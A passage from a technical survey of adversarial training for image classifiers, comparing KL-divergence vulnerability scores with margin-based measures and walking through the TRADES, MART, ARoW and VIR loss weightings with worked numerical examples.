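In *CRFL* (2021), Xie, Chen and colleagues apply the formula to noise in a network's parameters instead of its input, to guard against poisoned training data. In *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (2020), Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues use f-divergences, a broad class that includes KL and total variation, to extend this kind of guarantee to arbitrary types of noise. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) takes a similar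 approach with noise in both the parameters and the input.

Smoothing can guarantee a label against every attack of a given size because it limits the divergence. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the attack moves the picture a Euclidean distance d, the KL divergence between the distributions of the two noisy pictures is d²/(2σ²). Running both through the same classifier can't increase it. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, changing the label takes a divergence of at least 0.511, so at σ = 0.25 no change shorter than about 0.25 can do it. A full-budget change to a CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 1.74, about seven times that distance.

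These guarantees may be conservative. When Hayes attacked 400 CIFAR-10 images with PGD, the adversarial examples were 2 to 2.5 times the guaranteed distance from the originals. Hayes could not tell whether the guarantee was too conservative or the attack too weak.

A PGD score on an ordinary network is only a lower bound on the largest divergence that an allowed perturbation can cause. A score below the threshold therefore guarantees that the label is unchanged only for the perturbed picture that PGD found, and a program can read that picture's label directly from the output. The threshold is still useful for judging how large a score is for a particular picture.

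For ordinary networks, a guarantee against every attack needs some other limit on how far the output can move. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) uses Lipschitz constants, which cap how fast each logit can change as the input changes. No attack within the budget can change the predicted label if the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by more than the budget times the sum of the true class's Lipschitz constant and the largest Lipschitz constant of any class.

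### High scores without a change of label

A score above the threshold doesn't prove that the label has changed. If an attack moves the output from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), the score is 0.452, about 18 times the threshold of 0.025, but the first class still has the highest probability. The score is high because the third class has lost nearly all its probability, which contributes 0.599, while the second class's gain contributes −0.147.

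The within-pair part of the divergence better indicates how close the label is to changing. It is 0.023 here, just under the threshold, as expected for a nearly tied output. The other 0.429 comes from the drop in the third class's probability. With three or more classes, even a very high score doesn't prove that the label changed, because the total divergence grows without limit as a minor class's probability approaches zero.

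With only two classes, no third class can inflate the score, so if the attack lowers the top class's probability, the label changes exactly when the score reaches the threshold (counting a tie as a change). If the attack raises that probability, the score can pass the threshold while the network becomes more confident in the same label. For example, moving from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.9, 0.1) gives a score of 0.406, against a threshold of 0.005. This can happen when the network misclassifies the clean input, because an attack that lowers the true class's probability then raises the probability of the predicted class.

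### Low scores on examples that are already wrong

A two-class linear model illustrates how the score differs between right and wrong predictions. The true class's logit margin is a weighted sum of the brightness values plus a constant. The attack lowers this margin the most by moving each value by the full budget against the sign of its weight. If no value hits the limits of the valid range, the margin falls on every picture by the same amount s, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. With 3,072 values scaled from 0 to 1 and a budget of 8/255, an average absolute weight of 0.021 is enough for s = 2.

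| True class's margin, before → after | Prediction, before → after | Score | Threshold | Score ÷ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 2 | right → right | 0.073 | 0.603 | 0.12 |
| 1 → −1 | right → wrong | 0.462 | 0.111 | 4.2 |
| −1 → −3 | wrong → wrong | 0.273 | 0.111 | 2.5 |
| −3 → −5 | wrong → wrong | 0.053 | 0.502 | 0.11 |

The score is low when the network is confident, whether or not it is right. The picture that starts at −3 is confidently wrong, yet it scores lower than the safe picture that starts at 4, even though its loss rises from 3.05 to 5.01 and the safe picture's rises only from 0.02 to 0.13. The picture that starts at −1 is also wrong, but less confidently, and it scores higher, at 0.273.

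This result depends partly on the attack. A cross-entropy attack, such as the one VIR uses, pushes a wrong prediction away from the correct class. Kim and colleagues' proof implies that a KL attack would tend to push it towards the correct class. Moving the last picture from −3 to −1 instead would raise its score to 0.170.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) gives a general limit on the score. The KL divergence can't exceed one-eighth of the square of the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes. For s = 2 the limit is 0.5, and the linear model reaches a maximum of 0.474 at a clean margin of about 0.65.

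Confident outputs stay far below that limit, with any number of classes. *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) proves a bound for K classes when no logit changes by more than R and the same class leads by at least m before and after:

KL ≤ K(K − 1) R² e⁻ᵐ

With ten classes and R = 1, the bound is 0.030 when m = 8 and 0.0006 when m = 12. The leading class can be incorrect.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) gives an extreme example of a large logit change with a low KL divergence. It compares the output probabilities (τ, 1 − τ) and (τ², 1 − τ²). As τ approaches zero, the difference between their logits grows without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero. With τ = 0.01, the probability of the first class drops from 1% to 0.01%. If that is the true class, its logit margin falls by 4.6 and its loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, but the KL divergence is only 0.036.

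Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six milder changes to test images, including small rotations, noise and blur, and recorded how often the predicted label stayed the same and how much the confidence changed. Many wrong predictions on a retinal-imaging dataset were again stable, even after the researchers retrained the whole network for the task. This was partly because the classes had different frequencies in the training and test data.

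Kalita and Singh also compared clean images with similar logit margins to test whether the size of the logit change could identify the errors. It scored 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of these changes was an adversarial attack, but the result is a reason not to treat stability as evidence that a prediction is correct.

### Reading a score against its own threshold

Fakorede and colleagues use the raw score in VIR and set no threshold for a change of label. They multiply the score by a second factor that rises as the model's probability for the true class on the clean picture falls. This partly offsets the low scores of pictures the model confidently misclassifies. MART, a training method covered in a later section, handles misclassified pictures separately.

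The arithmetic suggests comparing each score with that picture's own threshold. This is an inference from the formulas, not a method with experimental support. It would sort pictures into three groups:

- The network classifies the clean picture correctly and the score is below the threshold. The attack it tried has failed.
- The network classifies the clean picture correctly and the score is at or above the threshold. The label may have changed, and the perturbed output settles the question.
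- The network already misclassifies the clean picture. Neither a low score nor a low ratio of score to threshold means that the picture is safe.

The ratio would make a poor training weight without a cap. For a clean output of (0.51, 0.49), the threshold is 0.0002, so a score of 0.01 gives a ratio of 50. The ratio also depends on logit scale. If an attack halves a two-class logit margin, the ratio is 0.20 when the margin falls from 2 to 1 but 0.02 when it falls from 8 to 4, even though multiplying every logit by four changes no predicted label. With two classes and an attack that lowers the top class's probability, however, rescaling can't move the ratio from one side of 1 to the other.

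Before anyone runs an attack, thresholds might also help predict which images will withstand it. Kalita and Singh do something similar with logits. They prove that a label can change only if the clean logit margin is at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the logit change. They measure the changes on a set of calibration images, which need no labels, and choose a cutoff that few of these changes exceed. A new image passes if its clean margin is above the cutoff. The chance that an image passes and then changes label stays below a level chosen in advance, and this guarantee held in all 84 runs.

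The same procedure should work with divergence scores. If 95% of calibration pictures score below 0.3 under a particular PGD attack, a new picture would pass if its threshold is above 0.3, which with two classes requires a top probability of about 0.87 or more. At most about 5% of all new pictures would pass and still change label under that attack, though the share among the pictures that pass could be higher. The guarantee would hold only for pictures from the same source as the calibration set, with the same attack and network, so each training update would require a new calibration.

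## What margin-based measures record and what divergence adds

How much the output must change before the label changes depends on how far the top class leads on the clean image. Most alternatives to the divergence score measure a lead like this, called a margin, and use it directly to estimate the image's fragility. They differ in whether the margin is measured in pixels, logits or probabilities, and in whether computing it requires an attack.

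### Counting attack steps

GAIRAT, the step-counting method from *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, checks the predicted label before each attack step and adds one to its count if the label is still correct. A picture the network already misclassifies therefore normally gets 0, and one that withstands all ten steps gets 10. Multiplying the count by the step size gives an approximate distance to the decision boundary, so with steps of 2 levels, a picture with a count of 3 would be about 6 levels away.

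This works only for the first few steps. With a budget of 8 levels, a brightness value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge of the budget after four steps, and the projection holds it there. If the label changes at the ninth step, the boundary is still at most 8 levels away. The high count shows only that the attack took a long time to find the error.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, object that step counts are discrete. Ten attack steps allow only eleven values, and the highest is ambiguous. Because the program checks the label before each step, an image first misclassified after the tenth step gets the same count as one that is never misclassified. On CIFAR-10, the images with a count of 10 included some vulnerable ones, which GAIRAT would treat as the safest.

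They also object that the count depends on the attack's path. They ran up to 50 steps of PGD on one picture. The loss stopped rising at about the 14th step and the predicted label never changed, so the picture got a count of 50 and looked very robust. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size followed a similar path at first, but its loss kept rising, and it changed the predicted label at the 15th step. The count fell from 50 to 14 for the same picture and network.

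Wang and colleagues also found that pictures with counts of 7 and 9 had nearly the same margins, and that margins varied widely among pictures with the same count. They take this as a sign that counts are unstable. This is weaker evidence than the 50-step example because it depends on the margin being the more accurate measure.

### Measuring the margin directly

The method that Wang and colleagues propose instead, MAIL (Margin-Aware Instance Reweighting Learning), uses probability margins. A probability margin is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability of any other class. For the cat picture, it is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 before the attack and 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3 after it. They define three measures:

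- the probability margin on the clean picture
- the probability margin on the perturbed picture
- the drop in the true class's probability from the clean picture to the point where PGD first changes the label, or to the last step if it never does.

The drop is the closest of these to the divergence score, since it also compares two outputs. But Wang and colleagues treat a larger drop as a sign of a safer picture, which is the opposite of how the divergence score is read. Their interpretation makes sense when the attack succeeds, because PGD stops near the boundary and a large drop means that the picture started far from it. It doesn't hold when the attack fails. If the true class's probability only falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the drop is 0.04, and the picture looks riskier than one whose predicted label changed as the probability fell from 0.90 to 0.45, a drop of 0.45. Their experiments mainly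 use the other two measures, and they settled on the perturbed margin, which did slightly better.

The logit margin is the same difference taken between logits. Wang and colleagues prefer probabilities because logits may have different scales for different classes, which makes images from different classes hard to compare. But probabilities level off as the logit margin grows. With two classes, logit margins of 8 and 12 give probability margins of 0.9993 and 0.99999, so the probability margin barely distinguishes two images that may differ greatly in how much perturbation they can withstand.

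The input-space margin is the smallest change to the picture that makes the network misclassify it, and it is zero if the network is already wrong. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, build a training method around it. Instead of using one budget for every picture, they train on each correctly classified picture at its own boundary, up to a maximum distance. Finding the exact margin of a large network takes far too much computation, so they approximate it:

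1. Run PGD with an initial budget.
2. If the label changes, search back towards the clean picture along the direction PGD found. If it doesn't, search further out.
3. Keep halving the interval until it closely surrounds the point where the label changes.

Suppose PGD succeeds at 8 levels. The program tests 4 levels, where the label is correct, then 6, where it is wrong, then 5, where it is correct again. The boundary in this direction lies between 5 and 6 levels. The boundary might be closer in another direction, so the result is an upper bound on the true margin.

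Ding and colleagues replace the highest wrong logit with a smooth combination of all the wrong logits to make training more stable. This moves the boundary to where the true class's probability is one half. An image with output probabilities of (0.45, 0.30, 0.25) is already over this boundary, although the network labels it correctly. The exact margin to the new boundary is never longer than the margin to the original one.

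The margin in a single direction can be much larger than the perturbation budget. Li and Spratling (2025) found that a large proportion of the less vulnerable training images keep their correct label even when the perturbation is about 30 times the budget. Distances that large are of little use for judging how vulnerable an example is to an attacker who must stay within the budget. The divergence score avoids this problem because it measures how much the output changes when the input is perturbed at the budget.

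Newer methods still use margins. In *Vulnerable Data-Aware Adversarial Training*, Feng, Fan and Sun (2025) calculate each image's vulnerability from its margin and use it to leave some images out of adversarial training, reasoning that those far from the boundary add computation but little robustness. They report that the method is up to 76% more efficient than the best earlier fast versions of adversarial training, with better clean and robust accuracy, on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

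| Measure | How to compute it | Needs an attack | Needs the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step count | PGD steps taken from a correctly classified point | Yes | Yes |
| Clean probability margin | True class minus best other class, clean output | No | Yes |
| Perturbed probability margin | The same, perturbed output | Yes | Yes |
| Logit margin | True class minus best other class, clean logits | No | Yes |
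| Input-space margin | Smallest change that causes an error | Yes | Yes |
| Divergence score | KL(p‖q) | Yes | Only if the attack does |

### Whether the score is independent of the attack's path

Fakorede and colleagues describe VIR's weight as continuous and independent of the path, in contrast to GAIRAT's. The weight is continuous, but it is independent of the path only in the narrow sense that two attacks ending at the same perturbed image get the same divergence score, though their step counts may differ.

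But different attacks usually produce different perturbed pictures, and the two attacks on the cat picture gave scores of 0.373 and 0.027. In Wang and colleagues' 50-step example, PGD stalled before the label changed, so a divergence score from that run would also have missed the error that the better attack found. The perturbed probability margin has the same weakness, and only a margin computed from the clean output is fully independent of the attack.

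The step count normally stops rising once the label changes, but the divergence score keeps growing if PGD keeps lowering the margin. For a two-class image with a clean logit margin of 2, the score is 0.33 when the margin reaches zero, 0.83 at −1 and 2.33 at −3. An attack with more or larger steps can therefore raise the score several times over without changing the count.

The score degrades more gradually than the count as the attack weakens. A slightly weaker attack usually changes the output, and therefore the score, only slightly, whereas the count can jump from 14 to 50 when the attack just misses the boundary.

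### What divergence can add

A margin describes the network's output on a single input, while the divergence score measures how much the output changes between the clean and perturbed inputs. Suppose an attack moves one example's two-class output from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.55, 0.45) and another's from (0.60, 0.40) to the same output. Both examples have a perturbed margin of 0.10, but their divergence scores are 0.544 and 0.005 because the attack changed the first output a lot and the second very little. Weighting by perturbed margin alone would treat the two examples equally.

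A program could also detect this change by recording both the clean and perturbed margins. With two classes, the two probability margins fully determine both outputs, so the divergence score adds no information and only combines the margins into one number.

With three or more classes, the score also includes changes in the output that neither margin measures. Suppose the clean output is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), with the true class first. One attack moves it to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and another to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The probability margin falls from 0.3 to 0.1 in both cases, but the scores are 0.023 and 0.133. The second score is higher because that attack moved probability from the true class to the third class. The second attack still brings the network no closer to an error than the first, since the logit margin is 0.29 after the second and 0.22 after the first.

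#### Use without labels

With a KL attack, the divergence score needs no labels, so it can be used in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied it to sentences in *Uncertainty Sentence Sampling by Virtual Adversarial Perturbation*. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts, so they perturbed the list of numbers that BERT, a language model, uses to represent each sentence. They found the worst change to each list with Miyato's power iteration. In each of ten rounds, they grouped these changes into 100 clusters and requested a label for the sentence whose change was nearest each cluster's centre.

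The method matched or beat the alternatives on four datasets of news, film reviews and medical abstracts. This is good evidence for label-free perturbations, but not for the divergence score, because the method clusters the directions of the perturbations and ignores the size of the divergence. Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that does use the size (Yu and Pao, 2020). It keeps the 10% of sentences with the highest divergence and takes equal numbers from each predicted class. It generally did worse than clustering, but this may be partly because clustering picks more varied sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the score.

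The difference between the two highest logits is a margin that requires neither a label nor an attack. Not needing labels matters little in adversarial training, because every image normally has one. VIR itself uses the label both in its attack and in the factor of its weight other than divergence.

#### Sensitivity at equal margins

The strongest reason to compute a divergence is that a network can be more sensitive to perturbations around some images than around others. The margin on a clean image measures how far the network's output is from a misclassification, but not how quickly an attack reduces that margin.

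The table gives four two-class examples, constructed so that the logit margin falls steadily as the perturbation grows, at a rate that differs between pictures. The attack uses the full budget of 8 levels.

| Picture | Logit margin, before → after | Input-space margin | Divergence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 → 1.5 | 32 levels | 0.015 |
| B | 2 → −1 | 5.3 levels | 0.829 |
| C | 2 → −2 | 4 levels | 1.523 |
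| D | 0.5 → −0.5 | 4 levels | 0.122 |

A and B have the same clean logit margin and the same clean probability margin, 0.76. Any method that relies on the clean margin gives them the same weight, yet the attack makes the network misclassify only B. B's score is about 56 times as high as A's. The difference in sensitivity needn't be large at any single input. If the network has 3,072 inputs scaled from 0 to 1, an average absolute gradient of 0.005 produces A's fall in margin and one of 0.031 produces B's.

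The input-space margin also separates A and B, because it is the logit margin divided by the rate at which the attack reduces it. It puts C and D at the same distance from an error, although C's divergence score is more than 12 times D's. C's score is higher because the model starts out more confident on C than on D and ends up more confidently wrong. Whether that makes C more fragile depends on the purpose. For finding the pictures closest to the boundary, the divergence score ranks B and D in the wrong order, because D is closer but scores much lower.

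Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that two images with the same input-space margin, or distance from the decision boundary, may differ greatly in how much of the space around them the model misclassifies. The divergence score doesn't capture this difference either, because it is computed from only one perturbed version of each image.

### When the clean margin is enough

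If the network were equally sensitive around every picture, the attack would add no information beyond the clean margin. This is the case in the two-class linear model described earlier, where the clean margin determines the divergence score. In such a model the margin is strictly more informative than the divergence, because pictures with different margins can have the same score. For example, when the attack lowers every margin by 2, a correctly classified picture with a margin of 4 and a misclassified one with a margin of −2.65 both score 0.073.

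Ngnawé and colleagues tested how close real networks come to this. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking pictures by logit margin, the gap between the two highest logits, gives the same order as ranking them by input-space margin. They proved that margin consistency is necessary and sufficient for a cutoff on the logit margin to separate robust pictures from fragile ones, whatever the attacker's budget.

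They then estimated input-space margins for all 10,000 test images on 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. They used an attack that searches for the nearest point at which the label changes, with no limit on distance. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 on 30 of the networks. A value of 0.75 means that about seven in eight pairs of images are in the same order under both margins.

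| Network (CIFAR-10) | Rank correlation | Robust pictures wrongly flagged when the cutoff catches 95% of fragile ones |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, ResNet-18 | 0.75 | 23% |
| TRADES, ResNet-18 | 0.74 | 31% |
| MMA | 0.28 | 83% |

For most of these networks, one forward pass on the clean picture gives much of the information that an attack would give, but the remaining errors are large enough to matter. On the TRADES network, a cutoff that catches 95% of the fragile pictures also flags nearly a third of the robust ones.

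MMA, the method designed to enlarge input-space margins, had the weakest correlation, and the other exception had a correlation of 0.43. For these two networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict the input-space margin from the classifier's features just before the logits. Its predictions correlated more strongly with the input-space margin, at 0.57 and 0.62. The features therefore contained information about sensitivity that the logit margin had lost, and this information can be recovered without an attack.

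They explain margin consistency by proposing that the network preserves distances between inputs when it maps them to features, up to a common factor, at least in directions that lead to the boundary. This is close to the equal sensitivity of the linear model. A cap on sensitivity wouldn't be enough, because a network can stay below the cap everywhere and still be far more sensitive around some images than others.

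These results weaken the case for divergence but don't settle it. Ngnawé and colleagues measured fully trained networks on test images, while a training method scores training images on a network that is still changing. They suggest that very long training could destroy the consistency, as the features of each class collapse towards a single point. They didn't test the divergence score, so their correlations don't show whether it would rank images better or worse than the logit margin. The saving in computation matters mostly outside adversarial training, because adversarial training has to run the attack anyway.

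### The return to margins in 2024

Three of VIR's four authors later chose measures that use only the clean output. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, change the size of the attack on each picture instead of the weight of its loss. Their rule is

εᵢ = ε · exp(α · dᵢ)

Here ε is the usual 8/255, dᵢ measures how robust the image is, and α sets how strongly dᵢ affects the budget. One choice for dᵢ is the clean margin, which is called a logit margin but computed from probabilities. With α = 0.58, a margin of 1 gives a budget of about 14/255, and a margin of −1 gives about 4.5/255. Training therefore uses stronger attacks on more robust images.

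The other choice is a modified standard deviation, which measures how far all the probabilities lie from that of the true class:

d = √( Σₖ (pₖ − p_y)² / K )

Like the divergence score, this measure takes every class into account, but squaring removes the sign, so a confident mistake is scored as safer than complete uncertainty. With ten classes, the measure is 0.95 for a picture that the network classifies correctly with near certainty, 0.32 for one that it misclassifies with near certainty, and 0 when it gives every class the same probability.

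Both choices improved robust accuracy. For a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.95% with standard adversarial training to 49.96% with the margin and 50.01% with the standard deviation. Some of the gain may come from larger budgets overall, since most training images have positive margins and so get budgets above 8 levels, while the standard method used 8 for every image.

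The results don't show that margins are better than divergence. Fakorede and colleagues had a practical reason to choose a measure that needs no attack, because the program has to set the budget before it runs the attack and the divergence score exists only afterwards. Using divergence here would take a second attack on every image or a score saved from an earlier epoch.

#### The theorem on high-loss pictures

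The 2024 paper justifies its budgets with a theorem about two pictures attacked with the same budget. According to the theorem, the picture with the higher loss before the attack will also have the higher loss afterwards, and its loss will rise by more. If this held for every network, the clean loss would be enough to rank pictures by the damage an attack does.

The proof first treats the loss as linear near the clean image, so that the rise in loss equals the perturbation budget times the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. It then uses a lemma from earlier work on importance sampling, according to which a higher loss always comes with a larger gradient.

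Neither step holds in general, and the lemma's assumptions rule out the differences that divergence might detect. With two classes, the size of the loss's gradient is the probability of the wrong class multiplied by the sensitivity of the logit margin to the pixels. The probability rises with the loss, but the sensitivity can take any value. The lemma holds only if the sensitivity is the same for every picture, or at least never falls enough to cancel the rise in that probability.

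C and D in the table above are a counterexample to both parts of the theorem. D has the higher clean loss, at 0.474 compared with 0.127 for C, but the attack raises D's loss by only 0.500, to 0.974, and C's by 2.000, to 2.127. C's gradient is already larger than D's at the clean picture, so the straight-line approximation doesn't cause the failure.

The theorem may still describe a common tendency. The strong correlations that Ngnawé and colleagues found suggest that sensitivity is fairly uniform in many adversarially trained networks, and the more uniform it is, the more often the theorem's conclusion will hold. But even if sensitivity were perfectly uniform, the pictures with the highest loss wouldn't have the highest divergence, because confident mistakes have high loss but low divergence.

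### Whether divergence measures lost features

In 2023, Fakorede and colleagues gave a different reason for using divergence. Following earlier work by Ilyas and others, they divide the features a network learns into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature still indicates the true label after an attack. A non-robust feature, such as a faint texture common in photographs of cats, helps to classify clean pictures, but a small perturbation can remove it or make it indicate the wrong class. They argue that attacks remove more useful features from some pictures than from others, and that the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs measures this loss.

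They didn't measure features directly, and newer evidence makes the argument harder to accept as a general account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) shows that some adversarial examples, called adversarial bugs, hardly involve such features. A bug exploits a blind spot in one particular set of parameters, while an attack on a real feature of the data should also affect other networks that learned the same feature.

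To tell the two apart, they trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs. They computed the Jensen-Shannon distance between the average output on the clean picture and the average output on the perturbed one, and divided it by the typical distance between outputs on clean pictures of the two classes. A result near 0 indicates a bug, while a result near 1 means that the perturbation changes the average output about as much as replacing a clean picture of a cat with one of a dog would.

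A further test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues took two sets of perturbed images and applied the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. About 95% of the images from an ordinary PGD attack kept the attacker's target label. Of the images designed to fool only one network, about 4% kept the target label and 86% returned to their correct label.

This matters for VIR because it measures divergence only on the attacked network. A bug and a lost feature can each change that network's output completely, so both can receive the same high score. Crawford and colleagues also measure divergence between clean and perturbed outputs, but they do so on networks that the attacker didn't target, so their measure can separate the two causes.

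The mix of causes depends on the size of the attack. On ordinarily trained networks, weak attacks often produced bugs, and stronger ones mostly changed features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs under small perturbations, and on CIFAR-10 it took a perturbation of about 32/255 to change features substantially. VIR trains with perturbations a quarter of that size, which is a reason to doubt that its scores mainly measure lost features. The evidence is indirect, since Crawford and colleagues used a longer attack aimed at a chosen wrong class and counted only the attempts that succeeded. They also expect most cases to fall between the two extremes.

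VIR could work even if this rationale is wrong. A large divergence shows that the current network is unstable around an image, which may be reason enough to train on that image more, whatever the cause. But the cause could affect how long the score stays useful. A non-robust feature is part of the data, so the network can come to rely on it again in later passes. A blind spot depends on the network's current parameters and may disappear within the next few updates.

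## Turning the score into a training weight

Adversarial training can use the divergence score as a penalty or as a weight. TRADES adds the score to the loss as a penalty, so that each update changes the parameters to make the divergence smaller. VIR treats the score as a fixed number and multiplies each example's loss by it, so that examples with higher scores count for more in the update. MART (2020) and ARoW (2023) keep the divergence as a penalty but multiply it by a factor that depends on the network's confidence.

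### The penalty in TRADES

For an example with clean output p, perturbed output q and true label y, TRADES minimizes

CE(p, y) + c · KL(p‖q)

CE(p, y) is the cross-entropy loss on the clean input, and c sets the strength of the penalty. A common value for c is 6. (Some papers write c as λ and others as 1/λ.) For the cat picture whose label the attack changed, the loss is 0.36 + 6 × 0.373 = 2.60. For the milder attack, which did not change the label, the loss is 0.52.

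Even without an explicit weight, the penalty gives fragile examples more influence. The size of its gradient with respect to the perturbed "cat" logit is c times the change in that class's probability. That product is 2.4 after the successful attack and 0.6 after the milder one.

### MART and the misclassified examples

TRADES applies the same c to every example, including those that the network gets wrong before any attack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), a different team from the one behind MAIL, asked whether those examples need different treatment. They adversarially trained a small eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of the clean training pictures correctly. They then took the 13% that it misclassified and an equally large set that it classified correctly, and retrained the network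 several times, each time treating one of the two sets differently from the rest of the training pictures, which still went through ten steps of PGD.

| Change to one set | Effect when the set was misclassified | Effect when the set was correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| No attack during training | Robust accuracy fell drastically | Slight effect |
| FGSM instead of PGD | Almost no effect | Robust accuracy tended to fall |
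| KL penalty added to the loss | Clear improvement | Smaller improvement |

They concluded that, for misclassified examples, the choice of loss matters more than the strength of the attack. But the misclassified set holds the hardest 13% of the pictures, while the other set presumably holds correctly classified pictures of every difficulty. Pictures that the network only just classifies correctly might have behaved much like the misclassified ones, in which case difficulty would explain the result better than misclassification does.

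Their method, MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training), starts from a count of errors. Every example costs 1 if the network misclassifies its perturbed version. An example that the network already misclassifies costs another 1 if the attack changes its predicted label. Counts have no useful gradient, so MART replaces each part with a smooth function:

BCE(q, y) + c · KL(p‖q) · (1 − p_y)

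BCE(q, y) = −ln q_y − ln(1 − max_{k≠y} q_k)

In the loss on the first line, p_y and q_y are the probabilities of the true class before and after the attack. BCE is boosted cross-entropy, the usual cross-entropy loss plus a term that grows with the probability of the most likely wrong class. The factor 1 − p_y replaces a yes-or-no test of whether the network misclassifies the clean picture. For the cat picture with c = 5, the BCE is 2.12 and the penalty is 5 × 0.373 × 0.3 = 0.56.

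This factor does more than set a weight. MART differentiates through it, so an update can also lower the loss by raising p_y, and the incentive to do so is proportional to the divergence. That matters because MART has no separate loss on clean inputs. When Wang's team removed the factor, robust accuracy was lower throughout training. The KL term mainly helped late, after about epoch 80, by reducing overfitting. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

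MART gives its KL penalty the most weight where the clean output is least reliable. If the network gives a cat a 90% probability of being a dog, the KL term trains the perturbed output to match that mistake, and its weight, 1 − p_y, is at least 0.9. *The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Friend* (2023) describes this kind of alignment between misclassified examples as unnecessary or even harmful. MART's BCE term pushes the perturbed output towards the true label, so how much harm the alignment does depends on the balance between the two terms.

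### ARoW and its risk bound

Yang, Kong and Kim (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, weight the penalty by the confidence that remains after the attack. Their method, ARoW (Anti-Robust Weighted Regularization), comes from a bound on the robust error, the share of examples that some allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify. Let z(x) be a perturbed version of x that changes the predicted label, if the budget allows one. The bound is

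robust error ≤ P(clean prediction is wrong) + P(z(x) changes the label and q_y < ½)

where q_y is now the true class's probability on z(x). The proof is short. It starts from the same split as TRADES, into clean errors and correct answers that an attack can overturn. If an attack can overturn a correct answer, z(x) changes the label, and the new label must be wrong. The true class is then no longer the most probable, so its probability can't be above one half. Every overturned answer therefore falls under the second term.

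The two sides are equal when there are two classes, but with more classes the bound can count an example twice, for instance if the network classifies a cat as a dog before the attack and as a ship after it.

ARoW replaces each part of the bound with a smooth one. Since 2(1 − q_y) is at least 1 whenever q_y is below one half, it takes the place of the last condition, and the loss becomes

CE_smooth(p, y) + 2c · KL(p‖q) · (1 − q_y)

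CE_smooth is cross-entropy with softened labels, which are meant to make the probabilities more reliable. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the target is 0.82 for the true class and 0.02 for each of the other nine.

The theory doesn't fully apply to this loss because, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the KL divergence isn't an upper bound on the 0-1 loss for a changed label. Multiplying the divergence by a constant wouldn't help, because a label can change even when the divergence is arbitrarily close to zero.

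#### The opposite of MART's weight

Yang and colleagues also derive a bound that leads to the factor p_y, whereas MART uses 1 − p_y. An attack can overturn only a correct answer, and correct answers tend to have high p_y. Their proof assumes that a correct prediction always has a probability above one half. This is true with two classes, but with ten, the most likely class can have a probability of only 0.2. The bound can therefore fail as stated, and for ten classes it would need a factor of 10 in place of 2.

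The resulting method, CoW (Confidence Weighted regularization), still did better than MART. The table gives results for a large network, WideResNet-34-10, on CIFAR-10. The last column shows the lowest accuracy under any one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

| Method | Factor on the KL term | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MART | 1 − p_y | 83.17% | 51.28% |
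| CoW | p_y | 88.53% | 54.79% |
| ARoW | 1 − q_y | 87.65% | 55.17% |

The methods differ in more than the factor. CoW and ARoW train on clean inputs with softened labels, while MART uses the BCE on perturbed ones. MART also ran with a different weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. Splitting the results by clean confidence gives better evidence about the factor itself. Among test pictures with p_y between 0.3 and 0.5, 78 withstood AutoAttack under MART and 59 under CoW. Among those with p_y above 0.7, the numbers were 4,958 and 5,072. MART helped the uncertain pictures it emphasizes, but nearly all the pictures that either method can protect are confident ones.

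TRADES is a fairer comparison for ARoW, since the two losses differ only in the factor once both use ordinary labels. With those labels, AutoAttack accuracy was 54.31% for TRADES and 55.01% for ARoW. The gains were mostly on fragile pictures. Yang and colleagues sorted the test set by q_y on a separate, adversarially trained network. The number of pictures that withstood PGD rose from 317 to 357 in the most fragile group, but only from 3,524 to 3,529 in the most robust group. ARoW's advantage under AutoAttack depended on averaging the parameters over the later epochs. Without averaging, TRADES scored slightly higher (53.16% against 52.95%), though ARoW's clean accuracy was still about two points higher.

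### VIR, line by line

VIR goes a step further and makes the divergence itself part of the weight. For each example in a batch, the procedure that Fakorede and colleagues published is:

1. Run PGD to find the perturbed input, and compute p and q.
2. Compute S_v = α · exp(−γ p_y). This is high when the network has little confidence in the true class on the clean input.
3. Compute S_d = KL(p‖q), the divergence score.
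4. Set the weight w = S_v · S_d + β.
5. Multiply the example's loss by w and update the network.

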